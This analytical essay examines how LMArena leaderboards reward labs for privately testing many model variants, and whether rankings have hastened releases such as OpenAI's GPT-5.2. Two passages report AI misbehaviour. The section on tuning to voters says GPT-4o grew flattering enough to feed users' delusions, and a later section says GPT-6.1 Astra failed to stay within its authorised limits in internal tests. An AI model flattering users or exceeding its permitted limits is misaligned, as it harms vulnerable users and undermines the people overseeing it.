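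Models do not always name their maker correctly. Some of the unreleased models that called themselves ChatGPT were part of an LMArena experiment that forwarded each prompt to other companies' models. The three months studied also fell just before a Meta launch, so Meta's count is weak evidence of how much it usually tests.

Singh and colleagues concluded that Arena favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submit more models because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

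That is a good answer to the charge that Arena turned small developers away, for which the researchers have no direct evidence, but a weaker one to the complaint that small developers did not know what they could ask for. Arena pointed to its public March 2024 policy on unreleased models, but in the same reply it promised that a future policy would explicitly allow several variants, so the old one apparently did not.

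### How much luck is worth

Suppose a laboratory submits 27 identical variants, and each gets enough votes for a 95% interval of ±10 points, which means a standard error of about 5 points. Their scores will scatter around the same true value, and the highest of the 27 will on average be 2.0 standard errors above it. If the laboratory publishes only that score, it can expect the score to be about 10 points too high.

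The boost that luck gives the top score grows slowly with the number of variants. If the models are identical, the highest score is about 3 points too high with two variants, 8 with ten and 11 with fifty. Measuring each variant's score to within ±10 points takes roughly 4,600 votes, so testing 27 variants takes about 125,000.

Singh and colleagues gave much higher figures. They simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200, and the best of 20 scored about 50 points above that average. A summary box in the paper still gives a figure of about 100 points for 10 variants. That number is probably left over from an earlier version, since Arena also disputed a figure of 100 in its reply.

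The size of the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. The best of 20 draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note from Arena's side, correctly objects that the result comes entirely from the researchers' choice of spread and not from anything measured on Arena.

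Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. For the same case, Singh and colleagues' formula for identical variants gives about 18 points, but it is an approximation that runs a little high. An exact calculation gives 14, so the two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone differ by only a few points.

Arena calls a gain of this size minimal. An 11-point lead means a win rate of 51.6%, which is a small difference in quality, but it exceeds the 7 points between the top two models on the text leaderboard in late November 2026. Rivals can also test many variants, which cancels much of the advantage. If one laboratory publishes the best of 27 identical variants and another publishes the best of ten, the first gains only about 2 points over the second.

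The researchers also tested this on the real site in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the gap was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped.

The 17-point gap between the two scores was almost certainly noise. The margin of error on the difference is about 30 points, and two identical models would score 17 or more points apart about a quarter of the time. But selective submission exploits such noise. A laboratory with both results would publish 1069, and a newspaper that prints ranks would put that model four places higher than the identical one.

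### How quickly luck fades

Arena's strongest argument is that the votes it keeps collecting after a release pull a lucky score back towards the true one, because the developer did not use those votes to choose which variant to publish.

The argument is correct, but the effect of the luck can take a long time to fade. In the example of the 27 identical variants, if the winner keeps its 4,600 test votes, its undeserved 10 points fall to 5 after another 4,600 votes following release, and to 1 after about 41,000. New votes can also come slowly, as they did for Gemini 4 Carbon.

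In its reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the laboratory had tested more than ten models in parallel. Even then, the winner in the example would still have about 7 of its 10 points. Careful readers will notice the label, but a model in first place gets most of its publicity at launch, when the luck is greatest. Hays and colleagues point to a simpler solution, which is to use only fresh votes for the public ranking so that a laboratory gains nothing from lucky votes in private tests.

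Luck helps determine which model ranks first, even if every laboratory enters only one. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the winner's curse to leaderboards. The top model ranks first partly because of luck, so its score overstates its ability on average. Halving the expected error takes about four times as many test tasks. The paper recommends that developers claim the best result only when their lead is larger than this error.

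### Variants that really differ

Laboratories rarely have reason to test 27 identical models. They usually finish training with several candidates that differ in data or settings, and some are better than others. Part of the score gain from choosing the highest scorer therefore reflects a real difference in quality.

The table compares the two cases. Each score has a standard error of 5 points in both. In the right-hand columns, the variants' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use in one of their examples.

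| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if they really differ | Part of that gain that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 27 | 10 | 41 | 39 |
| 50 | 11 | 46 | 44 |

When variants differ this much, choosing the best one raises the score about four times as much as luck alone would, and new votes remove hardly any of that gain. Most of the 50 points in the simulation would therefore reflect lasting differences between variants, and Arena is right that this is not a statistical error. In its technical note, Arena says that helping to choose the best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder, an AI news site, quotes the team as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

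The 20-point spread is still an assumption. The only measurement comes from two variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered good candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The margin of error on that 38-point difference is about 34 points, so the variants probably did differ, but one pair gives only a very rough idea of how much variants usually differ.

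Singh and colleagues are also right that this practice is unfair, because a laboratory that tests ten variants will rank above one that submits a single model even if their research is equally good. Whether users benefit depends on how closely Arena voters' preferences match what users need, and the launch of Llama 4 gave reason to doubt that the match is close.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. Its launch post, which Willison reproduces, advertised Maverick, the middle model of the family, with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, but the model that people could download was a different version.

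*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder) reports that several testers found large differences between Maverick's performance on LMArena and elsewhere. Meta acknowledged that it had used a special version on LMArena. With style control switched on, that version dropped from second place to fifth, so the length and formatting of its answers explain a small part of its rank.

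Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as expected (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules.

The downloadable version of Maverick ranked far lower. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time. The often-repeated 32nd-place figure comes from an 11 April post on X, which the article reproduces.

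Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public Maverick 15th of the 101 models on its index of fixed tests at the time of release. A lucky gain of about 10 points is unlikely to explain the fall from second place to 32nd on the leaderboard. Meta had apparently made a version that voters liked much better than the one it released, and more votes would not have closed that gap.

Accounts of the episode often mention the 27 private variants, but nobody outside Meta and Arena can establish exactly how the two are connected. Singh and colleagues could see that the variants existed but not how they scored, so they could not show that the experimental Maverick was the highest-scoring one. Arena now requires the ranked and released models to be identical, which would rule out the swap but still allow a laboratory to release the version that voters liked best.

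### Learning from the voters' prompts

Private tests also let a laboratory see what voters ask, because Arena sends their prompts to the laboratory's servers when the model runs there. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from Arena and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic they had 62.8%, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared 29.7%. In their own tests, the researchers raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by testing three variants instead of one.

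Arena disputed the researchers' figure of 8.8% for open-source models. Its own official figure for open models was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the researchers count only models with permissive licences as open source and put models with restrictive licences, such as Llama and Gemma, in a separate category. Arena's correction is fair, because readers would probably take 8.8% as the figure for all open models, but it does not affect the estimates for OpenAI and Google.

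Arena shows leading models more often, which also gives more data to the largest laboratories, since they often have several leading models. In daily samples of 100 to 200 battles, Singh and colleagues found that one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the highest share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Picking the highest of many noisy daily figures exaggerates these shares, just as picking the best of many variants exaggerates its score.

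New prompts can be partly predicted from old ones. The researchers examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, a fifth of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

To see what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

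| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, a 112% increase. On Arena's scale that would be a gain of about 200 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models had adapted to Arena rather than improved in general.

Arena replied that the experiment did not take place on Arena, since ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters. The researchers had defended using ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, and a model trained specifically for such prompts might gain more with an automatic judge than with people.

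The experiment's starting model lost three-quarters of its battles against an ordinary small model, so it had much more room to improve than a leading laboratory's model has. Brief extra training on chat data would hardly raise a knowledge score anyway, so the flat MMLU results are weak evidence that the gain was specific to Arena. Arena's data probably helps a model on Arena, but the 112% figure does not show how much it helps a model near the top.

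Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study the incentive behind such training in *Leaderboard Incentives*. In their theoretical model, as Hays and colleagues describe it, a benchmark's maker moves first, and developers then decide how much to improve their AI models for that benchmark in particular. According to Raman and colleagues, the paper examines whether the resulting ranking still orders the AI models by their underlying quality. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also analyse a possible remedy called tune-before-test.

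In an invented example, model X has a true strength of 1500 points and model Y 1490, and a month of training aimed at the benchmark adds 20 points to either model's score. If only Y's maker does this training, Y wins by 10 points. If both companies do it, X wins by 10, as it would have without the training, and each company has spent a month without changing the ranking. Neither can safely skip the training. Testing many variants and publishing the best creates the same pressure, because a laboratory that doesn't do it falls behind those that do.

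### Clones as lottery tickets

Singh and colleagues showed by experiment that identical models can get different ranks. Hays and colleagues set out to prove when a laboratory gains by entering such clones. They assumed, in Arena's favour, that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that every entry is public, which rules out secret testing. A laboratory's goal is to have one of its models come first.

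Entering a clone of a model gives the laboratory a second score from a new random draw of votes, and only the better score counts. The clone also adds a competitor for every other model, which can shift their scores slightly up or down. Hays and colleagues prove that this shift becomes small as the number of votes and models grows. With enough votes and models, entering a clone benefits the maker if the model has some chance of ranking first on a list the maker cares about and the maker is not already sure to win it.

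In the simplest example, n laboratories each enter one equally good model, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one laboratory enters k copies of its model, its chance becomes k/(k + n − 1). With ten laboratories, entering five copies raises a laboratory's chance from 10% to 36% and lowers each rival's to about 7%.

The researchers then simulated the effect of clones on Arena's real leaderboards. They treated the scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and used them to generate random votes, with the same number of votes for each pair of models as on the real leaderboard. They added one to five copies of one model at a time and recorded the rank of its best copy. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Each further clone also helped, but a little less than the one before.

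The gains from cloning were largest on the lists for coding, expert prompts and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models and many models with nearly the same score. They were much smaller on the main text list. The best models also gained little, partly because a model that never falls below third place can rise by two places at most. Cloning is therefore more useful for moving up the middle of a specialised list than for taking first place overall.

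A laboratory can benefit from this without planning it. If the six Anthropic models clustered in the top ten in late November 2026 were equally strong, the highest-scoring one would score about three points too high by luck alone.

Adding copies of other companies' models can also raise a model's rank. Using about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found that copies of suitably chosen models could lift a model by as many as 15 places, though usually by one to seven. These effects come from the Bradley-Terry statistical model itself, so a carefully run leaderboard can have them too.

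### Asking laboratories to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a ranking method that removes the extra chance at a high score that a laboratory gets by submitting another variant. Each laboratory submits its models and ranks them in order of preference. The site collects votes and computes scores as usual, then goes down each laboratory's list. If a model scored higher than one the laboratory ranked above it, the site lowers its score until the two are equal.

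Suppose a laboratory enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1500 and ranks copy A above copy B. By chance, the votes give A 1490 and B 1510. Under the present rules, the laboratory has a model at 1510. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, B drops to 1490 because the laboratory ranked it below A. If the votes had gone the other way, A would have kept its 1510. The laboratory's best score is always A's score, so entering B does not give it a second chance at a high score. The site does not have to identify clones, which would be hard to do from outside.

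In the simulations, almost nobody gained from cloning under this method, although a few models in the middle of the lists still rose by up to about two places. If the laboratories ranked their own models correctly, the final ranking also came closer to the true one, often by tens of swaps between neighbouring models. This advantage persisted when their rankings contained moderate errors and disappeared only when a laboratory had about as many wrongly ordered pairs as there were models on the list.

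A laboratory may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open one, but it can win only the list of open models. If it truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model lowers the open one too. Hays and colleagues suggest two variants of the method. One applies the laboratory's order only where the confidence intervals overlap, so enough votes can override it. The other corrects each list separately, so a laboratory does best by ranking its models honestly, but the same two models can appear in a different order on different lists.

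The guarantee from Hays and colleagues assumes that all the models enter at once. On a live leaderboard, a laboratory could submit a clone, check its score, then submit another that it ranks above the first, and repeat this until one does well. They mention this as an open problem. A rule against simultaneous clones could therefore lead laboratories to release slightly different models one after another.

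### Selection and the pace of releases

Testing many variants takes time. The text list grew from about 3 million votes in the spring of 2025 to 9.2 million in November 2026, or very roughly 11,000 votes a day. If one laboratory's variants took part in 40% of these battles, ten variants would take about 11 days to collect 4,600 votes each, and 27 variants about four weeks. A 40% share is plausible, since three of Meta's variants appeared 59 times in the 152 battles that Singh and colleagues sampled on 12 March 2025.

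Later variants add less than earlier ones. In the table for variants that really differ, going from 10 to 27 adds about 9 lasting points and takes 18 more days. If leaders keep first place for five weeks on average, and only first place has value, a laboratory loses about 40% of that value by waiting 18 days. A laboratory that starts testing only when its model is finished should therefore try a few variants and release the best of them rather than wait for a perfect one.

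Private testing need not delay a release. A laboratory can collect votes while it checks the model for safety or prepares the launch. Meta's variants were on Arena from at least mid-February to mid-March, before a launch in April. Private testing can also get a model ranked sooner, because Arena can list a tested model on the day of its release.

How testing affects a release date probably depends on the result. A laboratory that learns its best variant would come fifth can quietly withdraw it and keep working, so the leaderboard delays that model. If the variant would come first, the laboratory has a strong reason to release it before a rival's next model beats it, as Hill and Stein's theory would predict.

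Publishing the best of several variants also makes small releases worthwhile. If Meta's variants differed as much as those in the table, the best of five would be about 23 points better than the average one, and that gain would last. Meta needed 16 points to pass Carbon at the end of November 2026, so one batch of five variants that were on average as good as its best model at the time would have been enough.

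The changes of leader on Arena in late 2024 fit this pattern. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November, an updated ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini retook the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that one company could lead twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. This inference is reasonable, though Google might have been working on the second model for months. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI announced an update of GPT-4o in a single tweet in March 2025, and that the model reached second place on Arena.

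A laboratory that has already tested several variants can respond to a rival's release within days, with a model whose score it roughly knows. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because the test results are private.

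## Whether rankings have changed release dates

AI companies keep their release schedules private, so outsiders can rarely compare a model's planned release date with its actual one. The best evidence is what people inside the companies have written or told reporters. Competition plays some part in almost every fast AI launch, so a case is evidence about leaderboards only if somebody names a ranking or a headline benchmark as a reason.

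Of these sources, a memo written for staff is the most reliable because its author was not addressing the public. Named executives are accountable for what they say, but they have a company to defend. Unnamed employees may speak more freely, or they may have lost an argument and want to tell their side.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when the chief executive gave his staff an Arena rank as a goal.

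### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025, and it topped Arena's lists for text, web development and image understanding, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. On 1 December, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff the "code red" memo, which put ChatGPT ahead of other projects. He also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to The Information, as cited in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

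A week later, the Wall Street Journal published Altman's line about Arena. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes his instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers users prefer. The fuller text, reposted on Low's blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), includes his example: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

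Other outlets add little to this. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, quotes the same line but takes it from the Journal. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Bloomberg's reporters confirmed the memo through their own unnamed sources, but wrote that Altman had not said exactly which fixes should come first. The only source for the Arena line is therefore the Journal's quotation from the memo. It is still good evidence, because the Journal quotes the line word for word and an OpenAI spokeswoman commented in the same article.

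The line is about how staff should improve ChatGPT, and Altman did not connect it with a release date. The evidence for that connection comes from what people said about GPT-5.2.

### The date of GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had come 97 days after GPT-5, according to dates in 9to5Mac. The site also cited a report in The Verge that OpenAI was planning to release GPT-5.2 on 9 December as its first response to Gemini 3, and wrote that the code red would reportedly bring the upgrade sooner than expected.

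On launch day, OpenAI's executives disputed this in a call with reporters. Their statements appear in Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), in VentureBeat, and in the account by Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. With the earlier reports, they give six claims about the date:

| Claim | Who made it | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| A new reasoning model would come out in the week after 1 December | Sam Altman | Memo to staff, relayed by the press |
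| The code red would bring the next model forward | People who spoke to reporters | Unnamed |
| Executives overruled employees who asked for a later release | People familiar with the matter | Unnamed |
| The code red helped the release but did not decide the week | Fidji Simo, head of applications | Named |
| The company had talked about this specific week many months before | Max Schwarzer, head of post-training | Named |
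| Outside testers had used the model for several weeks | OpenAI executives | Company statement that the testers could confirm |

These claims could be compatible. A company can tentatively choose a release week many months ahead, nearly postpone it, and then insist on the original date because a rival has just pulled ahead. In that case, Schwarzer would be right about the week, and the unnamed employees would be right that executives refused a delay. Gemini 3 would still have affected the release date by preventing a postponement.

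If the testers had used the model for three weeks by 11 December, it existed by about 20 November, within days of Gemini 3's release, so OpenAI cannot have built it in response. When Altman wrote his memo, the launch was already due the following week. Competition might have moved the launch, but only by days or a few weeks.

Executives and the employees who wanted more time both had reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI faced several lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, including a new one on launch day, so its executives had good reason to deny any haste. Simo told Axios that the model was safer than its predecessors. The employees had lost the argument for a delay. According to Low's copy of the article, they wanted the time to improve the model, and nothing in that copy suggests that executives cut a safety test short.

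### What the early release won

If OpenAI timed GPT-5.2's release to regain first place on Arena, it did not succeed. Shortly after launch, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* that he could not find the model on the text list, although it was second for web development. Later that month it was 14th on the text list, with the version using more reasoning in 17th, according to the small news site AIgazine. A January copy of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* still has Gemini 3 Pro first. OpenAI's best model there is the older GPT-5.1, in eighth place, and no version of GPT-5.2 is in the first nine. OpenAI could have found this out beforehand by testing the model on the site under a code name.

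GPT-5.2 did much better on fixed tests. It tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 73 on the Artificial Analysis index, and its Pro version was reportedly the first model above 90% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI could therefore announce a lead on launch day without Arena. Executives used these scores to advertise the model, but none gave a score as a reason for the release date.

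The Arena goal fits OpenAI's next update better. Altman planned another model for January, with better images, more speed and a better personality, and wanted to end the code red after that. In early 2026 a new chat version of GPT-5.2 entered Arena's text list in fifth place with 1478 points. That was 40 more than the first version, for an expected win rate of about 56% against it. AIgazine reports that Altman publicised the result himself. The memo seems to have influenced what OpenAI tuned its models for more than when it released them.

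### Customers in the same story

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release models quickly even without a leaderboard. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes a company losing ground to Google and Anthropic. Monthly users of Google's Gemini app had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million. An investor in Anthropic estimated that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen to 27%, behind Anthropic's 40%, but OpenAI disputed the estimate. The article also quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would "kill" OpenAI's business of selling model access to developers.

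The order of events also favours this explanation. In October, OpenAI declared a "code orange", a lesser alarm, and told staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth, according to the Journal. Gemini 3 took first place on Arena weeks later. OpenAI had also called earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

On the other hand, Altman postponed advertising and an expanded shopping service, which OpenAI was counting on for revenue, to improve the chatbot. This suggests he was worried less about the next quarter's sales than about losing users for good. Kahn and colleagues report his view that a company should never "let any competitor get oxygen". Arena would matter to him in that case because it measures whether people prefer a rival's answers. The memo's wording also supports this explanation, since Altman mentioned the top of Arena as an example of what better use of user signals should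 achieve.

There is little evidence that Arena in particular affected the release date, though I would not go as far as Simo and say that Gemini 3 had no bearing on it. An executive would have refused the delay whether they wanted to keep users or to be first on Arena.

### Tuning a model to please voters

The Journal's article describes a clearer case of a ranking affecting a company's decisions, though the decisions were about training. OpenAI relied heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers to train GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day. People who worked on the model said the pre-release versions barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI then put an anonymous version on Arena, where it did far better than expected. On release, GPT-4o took first place with a record score.

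Engineers kept using the same signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. Those signals favour answers that agree with the user, and by the spring of 2025 the model had become so flattering that OpenAI declared a code orange. Some users had fallen into delusions during long conversations, and families of users who had died by suicide or become delusional later sued the company. A support group has collected 250 cases, most involving ChatGPT. OpenAI says it is unclear how far the chatbot caused these illnesses, and that it has since reduced the weight of user feedback in training.

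All of this comes from unnamed employees, but several of them worked on the model, and the account is detailed. They describe Arena as one of several encouragements, since OpenAI also tracked GPT-4o's effect on daily users on internal dashboards. Altman was considering both when he wrote his memo. He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of user signals and could now benefit from them.

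Priority-race theory predicts that haste harms the qualities a ranking leaves out. A laboratory can make a model flattering at any speed, though, so flattery may have another cause even where it seems to fit this prediction. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for another six months, trained it on the same votes, and released an even more flattering model with a higher score. Meta similarly tuned its Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick to human preference.

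### Shortened safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes the same Financial Times report, so the three articles do not corroborate each other.

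OpenAI very probably shortened its tests, since eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind and the company's reply did not contradict them. A spokesperson referred the newsletter Obsolete to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities. But the reason given for the shorter tests is competition in general, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals without mentioning a ranking.

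The comparison with GPT-4 is consistent with pressure from either rankings or sales. OpenAI finished GPT-4 when no rival was close. Leads have since been so short that a laboratory testing a model for six months could expect the leader to change three or four times before release, and it would also miss six months of sales.

The testers may have been working on o3, which OpenAI released five days after the article. If so, that is another reason to doubt that a benchmark caused the hurry, because OpenAI had already received credit for o3's score on ARC-AGI.

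Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and announced that it led Arena, but did not publish a model card, the document describing a model's tests and limits, until mid-April. When TechCrunch pointed out in early April that the card was missing, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that the release was experimental and that Google had done its safety testing. Doshi did not mention the ranking, but the case shows that a company can publicize a preview's first-place rank weeks before it finishes the documentation for a full launch.

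### Models that companies held back

Several companies delayed or withheld strong models in 2026. If rankings controlled release dates, this should not have happened.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision hurt OpenAI's ranking on Arena. In mid-October, its older GPT-6 Astra was second for web development with 1786 points, 27 behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). It had dropped to fifth in IT之家's list of 16 November.

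GPT-6.2 Astra joined that list the following week in fifth place, with 1766 points, two more than GPT-6 Astra. A week later it was three points behind GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家's figures. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as popular with voters as these two models, OpenAI lost little by holding it back. OpenAI was also unlikely to do well on the text list, where none of its models was in the top ten in mid-October.

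Meta may have given up more. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was arguing at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to advertise Meta's restraint. If the delayed model was Muse Wonder, which came out in October, a September release might have given Meta first place on the text list for two or three weeks. Muse Wonder scored 1512 points in late November, while the leader on 7 September had 1507, and Google's Argon did not arrive until 30 September.

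Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in the spring of 2026, which ruled it out of Arena's list. The company did not need the model to hold the lead there, since its Claude Opus 4.6 models had remained first for text, according to Arena's March update. A restricted model can also earn publicity through scores on fixed tests.

These cases show that companies do not always release a model as soon as it could take first place. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary launches, where nobody has found anything alarming and the choice is between two weeks of testing and three. They also do not show whether rankings or customers cause companies to hurry. A company that shelves a model loses sales as well as a rank, so neither pressure was enough to force these releases.

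### Results without a release

Companies can also take credit for a model without releasing it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for school students, with 35 of 42 points. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the company did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini.

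Speed conflicted with checking in this case. The competition's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the organisers had asked laboratories to let the students be celebrated and to have results verified first. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had waited until after the closing ceremony. OpenAI got the headlines for two days, although both companies had the same score.

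OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

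Hill and Stein's model of scientists fits this contest better than it fits Arena. Only one laboratory can be first to prove a theorem, and the credit lasts, whereas a place at the top of Arena lasts a few weeks. Anyone with the training can also check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. A laboratory that can win recognition this way has less reason to rush the model's public release and more reason to rush the announcement of a proof, so the likely harm is an unchecked result instead of an unsafe product.

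Announcing a result without releasing the model only partly relieves the pressure to release it. Rivals learn what is possible, and customers ask when they can use the model. Outsiders also have to take the company's word for how much help the model had and how many attempts it needed. Most of what people pay for, such as reliable coding or pleasant conversation, does not come with a proof, so a laboratory that wants credit for it still has to let people use the model.

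### What data would show an effect

A launch schedule from October 2025 would settle the GPT-5.2 case. If it put the release in the second week of December, Schwarzer was right, and if it put the release in January, the unnamed sources were right. The outside testers, who included Box, Notion, Harvey, Shopify and Zoom, may have the planned date in their emails. The lawsuits against OpenAI could also bring internal records into court, but they concern harm to users, so the lawyers may not ask about launch dates.

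Researchers could check whether laboratories across the industry release sooner after they lose first place, but there are too few cases to detect a small effect. If the gaps between a laboratory's main releases had a standard deviation of 30 days, a study would need about 280 releases by laboratories that had just lost first place and 280 by laboratories that had not to tell a five-day difference from chance. The 30-day figure is an assumption, and a modest one beside OpenAI's gaps of 97 and 29 days in 2025. Raman and colleagues found only 106 changes of a developer's best model in two and a half years. If those were split evenly between the two groups, a study could detect only a difference of 11 days or more.

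Even a large sample would not separate the effect of losing first place from the effect of losing customers, since a better rival model can cause both. Changes in scoring avoid this problem because they can move a model down without any rival having improved, and they give customers no reason to leave. For example, the Arena team removed some misplaced prompts from its image-understanding leaderboard in September 2025, and on 26 October 2026 Arena began counting votes on images from its agent mode towards its image leaderboard. If a laboratory brought its next release forward after such a change lowered its model's rank, the rank itself would be the likely reason. However, most of these changes are small, and a laboratory can only hurry a model that is nearly finished.

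Arena's early-release route, which its older policy lacked, may offer the best evidence of whether rankings have changed release dates. It lets a laboratory get a model's score up to two weeks before the general release. If laboratories had been releasing models early to get a rank, some should now get the score first and delay the general release until just before the deadline. If customers set the dates, general releases should fall anywhere in the two weeks, or on the same day as the score. Arena's changelog gives the listing dates and companies announce their launches, so anyone could compare the two once enough models have used the route.

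## Whether different leaderboard rules would reduce the pressure

A leaderboard's operator decides when a model may appear and what counts as first place, and can therefore change how much the ranking rewards a quick release. Some people think public rankings are useful and that the harm they can do comes from particular rules, so they would rather fix those rules than close the leaderboards.

### The case for keeping the rankings

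Arena's founders argue that someone other than the makers of AI models has to compare them. Ion Stoica, a co-founder and Berkeley professor, said in 2025 that evaluation had often lagged behind model development, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*. In a funding announcement by LMArena (2026), chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos said, "We cannot deploy AI responsibly without knowing how it delivers value to humans."

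The founders sell evaluations, so agreement from critics carries more weight. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, accused Arena of favouring large companies, but it recommended better rules for the site and did not ask it to close. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) argues that laboratories can tune models to known tests and report only their best attempts, but it still calls the existing benchmarks valuable and proposes adding a stricter kind of test to them.

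A public ranking also lets people check companies' claims about their own models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, the model led on OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, but Arena's voters ranked it 14th. After Meta advertised a special version of Llama 4 Maverick, Arena added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower. Small laboratories benefit too, because voters don't see which company's model wrote an answer. Based on its Arena score in November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would win about 44% of votes against Google's best model, which few people would have believed if only Moonshot had claimed it.

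Closing every leaderboard would remove an independent comparison, while laboratories would still be rewarded for being first and would still claim to be, on tests they chose themselves. This is a good reason to keep rankings, but it doesn't show that better rules would slow releases.

### Showing ties

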